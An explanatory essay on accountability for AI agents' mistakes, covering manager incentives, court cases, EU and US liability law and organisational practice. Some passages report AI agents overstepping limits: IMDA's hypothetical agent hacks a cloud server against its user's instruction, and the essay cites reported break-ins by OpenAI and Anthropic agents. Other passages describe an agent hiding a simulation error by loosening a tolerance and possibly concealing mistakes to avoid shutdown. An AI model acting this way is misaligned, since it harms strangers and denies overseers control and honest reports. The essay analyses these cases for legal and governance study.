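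Sanctions that depend on outcomes are harder to defend because they would punish Beth and spare Amy for identical conduct. An employer might reply that it cannot observe how careful its managers are, and that failures are evidence of carelessness, as they sometimes are. Suppose 100 managers approve agents carefully and 1 of their agents fails, while another 100 approve carelessly and 10 fail. Careless managers would then account for 10 of the 11 failures, but punishing failures would also punish 1 careful manager and miss 90 careless ones. A failure is therefore a good reason to examine an approval, but a poor measure of how much blame the manager deserves.

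Failures that go unnoticed make the incentive worse. If an agent fails with probability *p*, someone notices a failure with probability *q*, and the manager then loses a bonus of *S*, her expected loss is:

Expected loss = *p* × *q* × *S*

If the agent has a 10% chance of failing, and a failure has a 50% chance of being detected and losing her a £10,000 bonus, her expected loss is £500. If she cancels the checks and the chance of detection falls to 10%, her expected loss falls to £100. Cancelling the checks therefore saves her an expected £400 without making the agent any safer.

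The retailer could avoid rewarding this by judging managers on the tests, limits and checks they put in place, and by reviewing some approvals that have led to no known failure. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci see the same weakness in relying on legal liability alone, because it leaves risky conduct unpunished when nobody can prove harm.

### Whether consequences can reach the agent

Two publications from 2026 disagree about how much holding people responsible can achieve. One, an article in AI Matters, a newsletter on AI from the computing society ACM, argues that calling a system "autonomous" hides human choices. Computer scientists call a system autonomous if it carries out operations without a prompt at each step, while moral philosophers in the tradition of Kant use the word for someone who can govern their own conduct by principles. Someone who confuses the two meanings may treat a payment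 made by an AI agent as the agent's responsibility alone and forget the people who chose its objectives and gave it access.

The article, which AIhub reposted, also acknowledges that training data, objectives, design and live inputs interact in ways that no individual fully controls. It concludes that when something goes wrong, "the failure is everyone's and no one's". Identifying the human choices involved therefore helps, but it does not solve the problem of many hands.

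In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) uses the term "accountability asymmetry" to mean that the threat of consequences can deter human operators but not AI agents. A human operator who considers a shortcut knows that she may lose her job for it, and this may stop her. An AI agent faces no such threat. After a failure, engineers may retrain it or switch it off, and its owner may pay damages, but none of these consequences falls on the process that chose the act.

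His main example is an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could finish the run by loosening a numerical tolerance, but that would hide the error the scientists needed to see. Making the agent better at predicting consequences might not help, because it might predict the damage and take the shortcut anyway. Giving it something to lose could make this worse, since an agent with an interest in staying switched on might conceal its mistakes. He therefore wants a separate process to check what an agent proposes.

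DeBardeleben agrees with AI Matters that people should not treat the agent as the culprit. In July 2026, an OpenAI system broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, taking roughly 17,600 actions over several days. He rejects the claim that the model went "rogue", because OpenAI had instructed it to look for advanced ways to break into systems, reduced its refusals and relied on containment that failed.

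The two disagree about whether to treat the agent's choice as separate from the choices of the people around it. AI Matters argues that talk of the agent's autonomy diverts attention from those people. DeBardeleben calls such systems autonomous throughout, and he needs to distinguish the component that selects an act from the people who deployed it because he argues that penalties for those people do not directly affect that component. AI Matters is more useful for deciding whom to hold responsible, while DeBardeleben's distinction is more useful for deciding what to repair. Disciplining the executive over the refund on day 34 will not by itself stop the agent from paying another late request tomorrow. It helps only if she or someone else then has a limit built into the payment system.

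However, he overstates the difference between people and machines for decisions that nobody notices. Fear of losing her job restrains a clerk only if she knows she is breaking a rule and thinks someone may find out. At a retailer that never compared the dates, a clerk who paid late requests would have had little to fear.

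## Who answers in law

A customer who loses money because of an AI agent can claim compensation without first finding an employee who deserves blame. She can sue the company that runs the agent but not the agent itself, because only the company is a legal person. What she has to prove depends on whether she relied on information from the agent, was harmed by the company's carelessness or bought a defective product.

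### Moffatt v Air Canada

In November 2022, after his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, the chatbot told him he could book at full price and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

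Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case in February 2024, wrote that this argument in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called that "a remarkable submission", as the law firm Lerners reports. The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's description of an argument the airline had not explained, although The Business Times presents it as the airline's own.

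Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Another page of the site stated the policy correctly, but he held that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another.

Moffatt won his claim for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone relies on. Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was misleading, that the airline had been negligent in making it, and that Moffatt had relied on it and lost money. The damages were C$650.88, essentially the difference between the two fares, according to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*.

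The Moffatt ruling does not bind other courts. Hedley's message to fellow legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats it as a small step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. But Moffatt won even though Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. A customer who relied on an agent's promise may therefore not need to explain why the agent made it.

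### Recovering a payment the agent made

The late refunds leave no customer worse off, so no customer will sue over them. If the retailer wanted its money back, it would have to persuade a court to undo the payments. A Singapore case from 2020, *Quoine v B2C2*, shows how difficult that can be.

Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, failed to update some security credentials, which cut its software off from outside prices. As a result, a trading algorithm belonging to another firm, B2C2, sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake and that B2C2 must have known it. The majority of the court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the algorithm, and let the trades stand because he had not known of any mistake. The dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have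 seen an obvious error.

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), doubts that the majority's test would work for AI agents, which can make choices their programmers never considered. The paper reports the discussions of a working group that IMDA convened from March to May 2026. Under the dissenting judge's test, traders would be less certain which deals a court would later reverse. Under either test, the retailer would probably need to show more than its own surprise to recover £40 from a customer who asked honestly and was told yes.

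### A booking agent that breaks into a server

Contracts and promises matter less when an agent harms a stranger. IMDA's working group examined this with an invented case in which a company, Y, sells a general-purpose assistant that can use a web browser. Alice, who uses it for daily tasks, tells it to ask her before it buys anything or does anything else with serious consequences. She later tells it to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight.

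The agent needs a document with Alice's details, but the cloud provider that stores it, Z, is down for maintenance. The agent breaks into Z's servers to get the document. This causes further downtime and exposes the files of other customers, some of whom become victims of identity theft. The agent writes in its reasoning that the break-in is a serious step and that it would normally ask Alice, but that she is asleep and the class might fill up.

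Z and its customers want compensation. The working group considered whether they could get it by suing for negligence, which requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and a reasonably foreseeable kind of loss caused by the breach. Most members thought existing law could deal with many cases involving agents, though claims would be difficult to prove. The group had more than 20 members, including staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta, but the published list has no consumer organisation, so the people most likely to bring such claims had little direct representation.

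### Duty

Under Singapore law, a duty of care depends on whether harm was foreseeable, how close the relationship between the parties was, and whether policy reasons weigh against a duty. The working group generally agreed that carelessness by any of the companies could foreseeably harm Z. A close enough relationship was harder to establish, because Company Y had no dealings with Z or Z's customers, and a duty to everyone an agent might reach would extend to the whole world.

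One reply is that Y sells its agent for large-scale use on other people's websites, so it should have the owners of those websites in mind. This is persuasive as applied to Z, whose service the agent was using, but less so for someone whose file happened to be on the same server.

The retailer's customers have an easier case. If the refund agent sends a customer's £40 to a stranger, her contract with the retailer lets her claim the money without proving carelessness.

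### Breach

A company breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable company would in its position. The working group started with what each party controlled.

| Party | What it controlled | What reasonable care might have required |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests and built-in limits | Training the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts, and disclosing remaining weaknesses |
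| Tool provider | The software that clicks and types in the browser | Possibly blocking known harmful sites; the tool itself worked correctly |
| Company Y | The agent's design and its approval features | Testing whether the agent obeys users and the law, and giving users a way to oversee it |
| Alice | Her instructions and how closely she watched | Telling the agent to ask before risky steps, which she did; possibly watching it work |
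| Cloud provider Z | Its own security | Industry-standard precautions, which it had taken |

Expecting Alice to watch the agent at midnight would defeat the purpose of having one. The group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user", and it is hard to see what more such a user should have done.

When nobody noticed the decision, the alleged breach is often a failure to look. The law asks what a reasonable company would have known, so normal log entries are a poor excuse if a cheap check would have exposed the problem. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the comparison as a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

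B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size. Suppose checking each refund against the original card costs £1,000 a year. Skipping this check is careless if the agent sends five £40 refunds a week to strangers, but reasonable if it sends one such refund every ten years, when the expected loss is £4 a year. Courts rarely have figures this exact, and a company that has never looked for a failure can't estimate P.

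### Foreseeability

A company may not avoid liability in negligence by saying, as companies often do, that nobody could have predicted its agent's action. IMDA distinguishes foreseeing that some harm might occur, foreseeing the type of harm, and foreseeing how it would come about. Courts generally require only the first two. A firm that deploys a trading agent may not foresee that the agent will steal from other users' accounts, but it can foresee that the agent might cause financial loss.

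The result then depends on how broadly a court describes the type of harm. Y could foresee Z's loss if it counts as "financial loss from a faulty assistant", but has a better argument that it was unforeseeable if it counts as "loss from a cyberattack", because breaking into a system is an extreme step for an assistant to take to book a class. Foreseeing that something unspecified may go wrong doesn't identify a type of harm. Some members of the group therefore went too far when they argued that, since everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly, everyone who supplies or uses one has foreseen unexpected harm.

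Y's argument has weakened since the paper appeared in May 2026. It has since become public that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems to complete their tasks. Each incident that a developer discloses makes the next one easier to foresee, so a company that releases a similar agent now would struggle to convince a court that it had no reason to expect a break-in.

### Causation

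Z must show that it would have avoided the loss if the defendant had taken proper care. The break-in may have resulted from the model's training, Y's design, Alice's instructions or a combination of them. The agent's written reasoning, if a court can trust it, suggests that a more careful instruction from Alice would have made no difference, because the agent had identified what she wanted and broke in anyway.

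Members disagreed about how serious the problem of proof is. Some thought courts could handle it as they handle other complicated accidents, for instance by dividing liability among several careless parties. Others thought a claimant might find it nearly impossible to learn what went wrong inside a trained model, because no one can state how much training data is enough or how varied it has to be.

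If the retailer's only failure was not noticing the problem, that failure can't have caused the first loss. Suppose the refund agent exposes a different customer's address every week for a year, and a reasonable retailer would have discovered this after a month. The retailer's inattention caused the later disclosures but not the first four or so. Customers affected in that first month would need to prove a different breach, such as careless testing.

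The working group also accepted that everyone in Alice's case might have taken reasonable care. Z and its customers would then bear their own losses under the law of negligence.

### When the evidence is missing

In most civil claims, the claimant has to prove her case, so missing records usually help the company. A court may draw conclusions against a party that destroys evidence, but a company has not destroyed evidence if it never recorded why its automated agent acted. The court may also presume that the computer was working, as courts did in the Horizon prosecutions of sub-postmasters.

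The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, covers people who suffer damage from a defective product, and it counts software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Under Article 9, a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can also take steps to protect trade secrets and require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when a log runs to millions of entries.

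Under Article 10, the claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence that Article 9 requires.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of damage.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it. The court also presumes a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but, even after disclosure, excessively difficult to prove, for example because of technical complexity. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

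Suppose an AI agent that organises a family's files deletes all their photographs. The mother can show that the photographs were there on Monday and gone on Tuesday, and that the agent had access to them. That should be enough to make her claim plausible. If the company refuses to hand over the agent's log, the court presumes a defect. If the company hands over a log that records only "task completed", she can argue that proof is excessively difficult and that a defect is likely.

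The disclosure rule is weaker against a company that kept no log, because Article 9 covers only evidence at the company's disposal. The claimant would have to rely on one of the other presumptions. Breaking the AI Act's logging rules, once they apply, might trigger the presumption for breaches of safety rules, but only if a court considered logging a safety requirement intended to prevent the damage the claimant suffered.

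### What the directive covers and where it applies

The directive imposes strict liability, so the claimant doesn't have to prove anyone was careless. In a negligence case, a developer could defend itself by showing that it ran every reasonable test, but liability under the directive depends on whether the product was defective. The developer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence would not normally cover a failure that occurs once in 2,000 decisions, even if the developer sensibly ran only 500 tests, because 6,000 random tests would probably reveal it.

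A manufacturer cannot escape liability merely because a defect developed after the product's release, if the defect came from software or updates under the manufacturer's control. This matters for an agent that passes its tests and changes afterwards. A claimant has three years to sue, starting when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. That helps people who didn't notice the decision that harmed them, though their right to claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

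However, the directive covers few of the losses a refund agent could cause. Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or the loss or corruption of private data. This excludes a late refund or £40 sent to a stranger. In IMDA's example, Z could not claim because it is a company. Its customers probably could not claim for identity theft either, because the agent leaked their data without destroying or corrupting it.

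Claims for other losses depend on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 directive. Member states had until the same date to write the rules into national law, and many were late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reported about two months before the deadline that only Hungary and Croatia had finished, while 12 states had started and 13 had made no significant progress. Germany published its act on 27 October. On 4 December Ireland had not published a draft, although its government had indicated it would meet the deadline, according to Matheson's *The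 New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

If an EU member state has missed the deadline for putting a directive into national law, an injured person there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may not be able to create a new presumption this way.

The national laws also differ, although the directive is meant to make them uniform. Eversheds Sutherland notes that Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from the difficulty test, which makes the presumption easier to obtain. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts can also order third parties, such as software suppliers, to disclose evidence. That could help when a retailer runs an agent but another company holds the agent's logs. But the court does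 not presume a defect if the third party doesn't comply.

The disclosure rules are still disputed. At a hearing of the German parliament in April 2026, the chamber of commerce DIHK asked for stronger protection of trade secrets, while a consumer federation asked for a right to evidence before a lawsuit begins (Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026)). That right would help someone who suspects an unnoticed decision but doesn't yet know enough to make a plausible claim.

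The UK may follow by treating software and AI systems as products under its own strict liability rules, as the Law Commission proposed on 8 October 2026. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

### For and against liability without fault

IMDA's working group considered a wider form of strict liability for agents. The model developer, the company that built the agent and the company that deployed it could all be liable, and the victim could claim from any of them. The companies would then divide the cost among themselves. In Alice's case, Z would get its money without having to work out whose mistake caused the break-in.

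Under strict liability, a company would have to pay for any harm its agent caused, however carefully it had tested the agent. Some members objected that this would discourage testing, but they were only partly right, because careful testing should reduce the harm. A company whose agents fail a tenth as often would pay about a tenth as much. As with managers' bonuses, though, the incentive weakens when failures go unnoticed.

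The objection about scale is more serious. A faulty kettle harms the people near it, but an agent with internet access could harm thousands of strangers. A small company could not easily predict or insure against such losses. The group discussed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses, capping the amount, or covering only victims close to the agent's action. The last option might allow Z to recover its losses but exclude its customers.

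### Laws against blaming the AI

California has barred Air Canada's argument by statute. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies when someone sues a person or company over harm allegedly caused by AI that the defendant developed, modified or used. The defendant can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law does not create strict liability, and the claimant still has to prove her case. The defendant can dispute causation and foreseeability, offer evidence that someone else was partly at fault, and use any other available defence. If the refund agent paid a stranger, the retailer could not argue in its defence that the agent had acted autonomously, but it could argue that no reasonable retailer would have foreseen the error. Lawyers may therefore use much the same facts to argue that an error was unforeseeable, and courts will have to decide when that argument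 is really the forbidden defence.

Two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, have proposed a narrower but harsher law. Their AI Agent Accountability Act, announced on 1 October 2026, would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The existing federal law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires someone to have intended the unauthorised access, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing.

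The Hawley-Murphy bill would change liability for hacking by AI agents in two ways, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent was capable of hacking and didn't implement reasonable safeguards. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop such conduct.

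That description leaves unclear whose recklessness would count, since software has no state of mind. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley refers to users who deploy agents "in a reckless way". On that reading, an operator could be liable for a break-in it never noticed if it had deployed the agent recklessly. The bill would not affect the late refunds, because they involve no hacking.

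The bill was still pending on 9 November 2026, when the law firm Dickinson Wright published *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law over its agents' conduct, and OpenAI is contesting the claim.

### What vendors' contracts shift to customers

A retailer that buys its refund agent may have to pay for the agent's mistakes under its contract with the vendor. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers, which it does not name, now makes its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. In IMDA's example, Y's terms read, "Users remain responsible for actions by the agent, which may sometimes take unexpected actions."

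Such a term mainly determines whether the vendor or its customer bears the loss. A contract generally binds only the parties to it, so Z could still sue Y whatever terms Alice had accepted. Article 15 of the EU's directive bars a manufacturer from using a contract to limit its liability to an injured person. Some countries also restrict unfair exclusions of liability, especially against consumers, though business customers usually have less protection.

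Vendors also commonly cap their liability. Suppose the retailer pays £2,000 a month for its agent, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees. If a fault in the agent costs the retailer £100,000, the retailer can recover at most £24,000. If the contract also makes the retailer solely responsible, it might recover nothing.

The working group worried that every company in the chain would disclaim responsibility, leaving only the end user responsible. A warning that an agent "may take unexpected actions" gives the user no specific precaution to take. If the vendor disclosed that its agent sometimes pays refunds after the deadline, the retailer could add a date limit. It would then be fairer to expect the retailer to bear the loss if it didn't add one.

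Contracts can also let a company reverse mistakes. IMDA gives the example of a company whose agents buy goods and whose employees review the purchases weekly. The company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week. That would help with a mistake an employee spots at the next review, but not with one that nobody notices for months.

### When executives answer personally

The executive who approved the refund agent would not usually have to pay the retailer's debts. Managers can be liable for wrongs they commit or direct themselves, but the company is normally liable for the rest. Some American officials want to change that for AI. Florida's attorney general has sued both OpenAI and Sam Altman personally, according to Dickinson Wright. Murphy wants the heads of big AI companies to "face prison time" for damage their products do. No court had ruled on Florida's allegations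 by early November 2026.

Britain has a more developed system for financial firms. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had known "they would not be punished for what they could not see". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most of the financial industry.

Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of the areas she is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can penalise her personally. It has to prove that:

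1. the firm broke the rule;
2. she was responsible for the activity at the time;
3. she did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

Parliament planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped this in 2016. The regime is therefore closer to negligence than to strict liability. Unlike in an ordinary negligence claim, the firm must settle in advance who is responsible for each area, so investigators don't have to start by finding that person.

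The TSB case shows what reasonable steps can mean when a manager relies on someone else's technology. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed badly, and many people could not use their accounts properly. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 under one of the regime's conduct rules, because he had accepted a supplier's assurances that it was ready without making sure that the bank had checked them adequately.

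Abarca's case involved a conventional computer system, but the same reasoning could apply to a bank executive who approved a refund agent because the vendor had told her it followed the rules. She could be held responsible without having seen any particular refund. The regulator would ask what she did to verify the vendor's assurance, and whether she arranged for anyone to check the agent once it was running. The retailer is outside the regime, so its executive has no written statement of responsibilities unless the company chooses to give her one.

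## How organisations can assign responsibility in advance

Few companies seem to have decided in advance who will be responsible for an AI agent's mistakes. In autumn 2026, researchers at the Wharton business school published a survey asking more than 1,000 business leaders who is responsible when an AI system makes a serious error. According to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, about a quarter chose the employee using the agent, another quarter chose that employee's manager, and a similar share chose the company's risk team.

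The question comes from *The Adaptive Advantage*, the fourth annual study of AI adoption by Wharton Human-AI Research and the market research firm GBK Collective. Knowledge at Wharton published it on 13 October as the *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026). Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026) reports a sample of 1,416 people at American enterprises, but this includes junior and mid-level employees as well as leaders.

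An even split across many companies does not prove that people within any one company disagree. One company may have given the job to managers and another to its risk team, and leaders from both may have answered correctly. Jeremy Korst, who co-led the study, offers better evidence of a gap. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that when he asks senior leaders who is responsible, they most often reply that they have never thought about it. This is one person's impression, though he has asked many senior leaders.

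In the same study, 48% of managers let AI carry out work only after someone approves it, and another 35% use it for suggestions or drafts. In both cases a person still makes the final decision, so "the employee using it" is a natural answer to who is responsible. The other 17% let AI act on its own, with monitoring or spot checks. The retailer's refund agent belongs in this last group, since nobody is obviously "using" it when it pays a refund on day 34.

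Asana, which sells work management software, asked employees a similar question. HR Dive reports that it surveyed 2,025 knowledge workers in the US and the UK in August 2025. The table combines figures from Entrepreneur and Startups Magazine's *UK companies lack accountability on AI errors*.

| Who is responsible? | Wharton: US business leaders, 2026 | Asana: knowledge workers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
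| The employee using the agent | About 25% | 20% |
| That employee's manager | About 25% | Not reported |
| The risk team | About 25% | Not reported |
| The IT team | Not reported | 18% |
| Whoever created the agent | Not reported | 9% |
| The AI vendor | About 10% | Not reported |
| Unsure | About 10% | 39%, including those who answered "no one" |

Asana's figures on blame probably cover only its 1,021 British respondents. Computing's *UK workers say AI agents are 'unreliable'* attributes them to British workers. Startups Magazine also reports that 64% find agents unreliable, whereas HR Dive gives 62% for both countries combined. The workers seem much less certain than Wharton's leaders, but the gap may not be real because the two surveys differ in country, year and answer options.

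ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* reports that a third of Asana's respondents did not know whom to contact about a problem with AI. An employee at the retailer who noticed a late refund might therefore tell nobody.

In an IBM survey of over 3,000 business leaders in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 98% of executives said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, according to TechRadar's *UK businesses are more excited about AI than ever before*. This suggests that companies are better prepared than other evidence indicates. But a director responsible for AI risk in general may not know about the refund agent, and an employee who wants to stop it at 9 p.m. on a Saturday probably can't call the board.

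### A named owner for each agent

The most common proposal is to give every agent an owner, a named person who is responsible for it and can change or stop it. Hvizdalova, the head of AI adoption at Make, told ITPro that an agent shouldn't be running if nobody's name is on it.

Named ownership is most valuable when a failure is spreading. Leeron Walter of the software company Teramind described a big American retailer where an employee had used AI to automate customer emails. According to Entrepreneur, the system's instructions contained a mistake, and in less than six hours it wrongly told over 18,000 customers that they had a refund or a cancelled order. At that rate, staff could have spared about 3,000 customers if they had known whom to call and that person had been able to stop the system an hour sooner. Walter did not name the retailer, and his company sells employee-monitoring software,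 so it profits from concern about such mistakes.

The main objection is that naming an owner is easy but may mean little. A manager who owns 40 agents would need a full working week each month to spend one hour on each. In *‘Intelligence may be scalable, but accountability is not’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), James Crowley of the consultancy Accenture says that companies build agents one at a time, "sometimes thousands". Owners also change jobs. The retailer could limit how many agents one person may own, and switch off any agent whose owner has left without a successor.

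An organisation chart should name the agent's owner rather than the agent. Emma Wiles of Boston University and her colleagues tested what happens when companies treat an agent as a member of staff. They gave managers 20 minutes to check five business documents with planted errors. They told some managers that an AI tool had produced the documents, others that an AI employee called Alex-3 had, and others that a human colleague called Alex had.

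Across all 813 managers, labelling documents as the work of an AI employee rather than an AI tool made no significant difference to how many errors they found. But Head Topics' *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる？* reports that managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts detected errors at a 17% lower rate when documents had the AI employee label. These managers were also 44% more likely to pass the work to someone else for review, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone*. Gaetano's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* adds that they assigned about 9 percentage points less of the accountability to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI system.

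The effect appeared only in a subgroup, so the evidence for it is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers. SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) reports that 23% of managers work at companies that list agents on a chart. If that share held in the experiment, the subgroup had about 190 people, split across three versions of the test. Still, SUCCESS reports no sign that treating AI as an employee helped people adopt it, so a company loses little by avoiding the practice.

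### When nobody can explain a decision

Some investigations cannot establish who was at fault because the log has a gap, the agent's written reasoning is unreliable, and everyone involved acted defensibly. An organisation can decide in advance that the authoriser is responsible by default in such cases. At the retailer, the head of customer service would tell the customer and the board what she knows, pay for putting things right, and decide whether the agent may keep operating.

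The best argument for this rule is that it creates a financial incentive to keep good records. Suppose good logging would cost her department £5,000 a year, and failures that nobody can explain cost £20,000 a year. If the retailer covers those losses from central funds, she saves £5,000 by keeping poor logs. If they come out of her own budget, good logging pays for itself once it prevents a quarter of them. The EU's product liability rules create a similar incentive by presuming a defect when a company fails to disclose evidence.

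However, the head of customer service doesn't control every record. An engineer may have deleted the log, or a vendor may have refused to hand it over. The rule can also encourage silence, because an engineer who knows why the agent misbehaved can leave her to answer for it. The retailer should therefore treat the rule as a duty to explain and repair, not as a finding of blame, and let her show that someone else caused the gap in the records. It should also treat hiding or destroying a record as a serious offence, whoever does it.

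Some authorisers will refuse to approve useful agents if they must answer for the unexplained cases. That is a drawback, but an authoriser who will approve an agent only if someone else takes that responsibility probably has too little confidence in the agent.

### What reviewers and batch owners can answer for

A retailer can also limit its reviewer's responsibility to the decisions she can check. Wilczek, the Basware executive, told ITPro that an employee who reviews one exception is responsible for the decision they are "genuinely able to make". The refund reviewer would be responsible for the 800 decisions a week she has time to check, but not for the other 9,200.

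Reporting how many decisions went unread is fair to the reviewer, and it prompts managers to ask who is responsible for them. If she instead approved all 10,000, managers could assume that someone had checked them all, even though 9,200 went unread. The main objection is that "I couldn't really check it" is an easy excuse. The retailer can limit its use by agreeing before she starts how many decisions she will check each week and what evidence she will see, and by occasionally adding invented late requests to her queue to test her.

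The retailer's reviewer also needs to be able to refer cases she can't judge to the manager without being penalised. In Wiles's experiment, 98% of managers in the control group asked for an extra review when it was free, but only 45% did when it carried a cost. If the retailer marks its reviewer down for every referral, she will make fewer of them.

For decisions that nobody reads individually, an organisation can make one person responsible for each batch. That person answers for whether a week's refunds, taken together, stayed within an agreed tolerance, such as two unauthorised refunds in 10,000. This covers every decision and directs the person's attention to the causes of errors.

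A low overall error rate can hide harm concentrated in one group. Suppose 40 customers a week write in Welsh, and the agent wrongly refuses five of them but no one else. Those errors are only 0.05% of all decisions, but they affect one in eight of the customers who write in Welsh. The owner should therefore report errors separately for different groups of customers, and any customer should be able to have a person review her case.

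A tolerance also means little unless someone can check whether it is being met. By the rule of three, the retailer would need 15,000 random checks with no violations to be 95% confident that no more than two refunds in 10,000 break the policy. At 200 checks a week, that would take 75 weeks. A tolerance that tight makes sense only for rules that software can check on every refund, such as the 30-day limit.

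### Blameless reviews and just culture

Many software companies review failures as a group and without assigning blame. *Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by Google engineers, describes the method. Reviewers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, and look for what led them to act as they did.

The best argument for this approach is that sometimes only the person who made the mistake knows certain facts. Suppose the engineer who removed the 30-day check during the postal strike remembers in April that she never restored it. She will probably tell someone if she expects help, whereas if she expects to lose her job, she may restore the check quietly, and nobody will look for the late refunds the agent has already paid.

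Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, though it makes exceptions for crimes and accidents.

A just culture protects people who make honest errors but not those who are reckless, since few people would accept a promise never to blame anyone. The psychologist James Reason made the idea well known in the 1990s. A 2014 EU regulation on aviation safety applies it by protecting staff who acted in line with their training and experience, but not in cases of gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, added a category between honest error and recklessness for risky habits that people no longer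 notice.

| Conduct | Example at the retailer | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | An engineer forgets to restore the 30-day check | Support her, and make every exception expire automatically |
| Risky habit | Engineers skip the launch tests after small changes, as everyone there does | Explain the danger, and make the tests quicker to run |
| Recklessness | A manager learns that the agent is paying late requests and hides it to protect his bonus | Discipline him |

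James Reason suggested a substitution test for difficult cases. An investigator asks whether someone else with the same training and in the same position might well have done the same thing. If so, disciplining the person involved will do little to prevent a repeat, because the next person in the job will face the same pressures.

One weakness of collective responsibility is that a customer who has lost £40 needs a particular person to reply to her. A blameless review can also protect powerful people. If an executive set an impossible deadline and the review concludes that "the process" failed, she escapes criticism along with the engineer. In his work on just culture, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that it matters who draws the line between error and recklessness. The executive who set the deadline should not decide whether the engineer who met it was reckless.

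The retailer can hold the review without blame while the owner still answers to customers and the board. Each repair the review identifies should have one named person and a date. Someone outside the department should judge any suspicion of recklessness, in a separate process.

### What current frameworks require on roles

Three widely used frameworks tell organisations to settle roles in advance, though none decides who should fill them.

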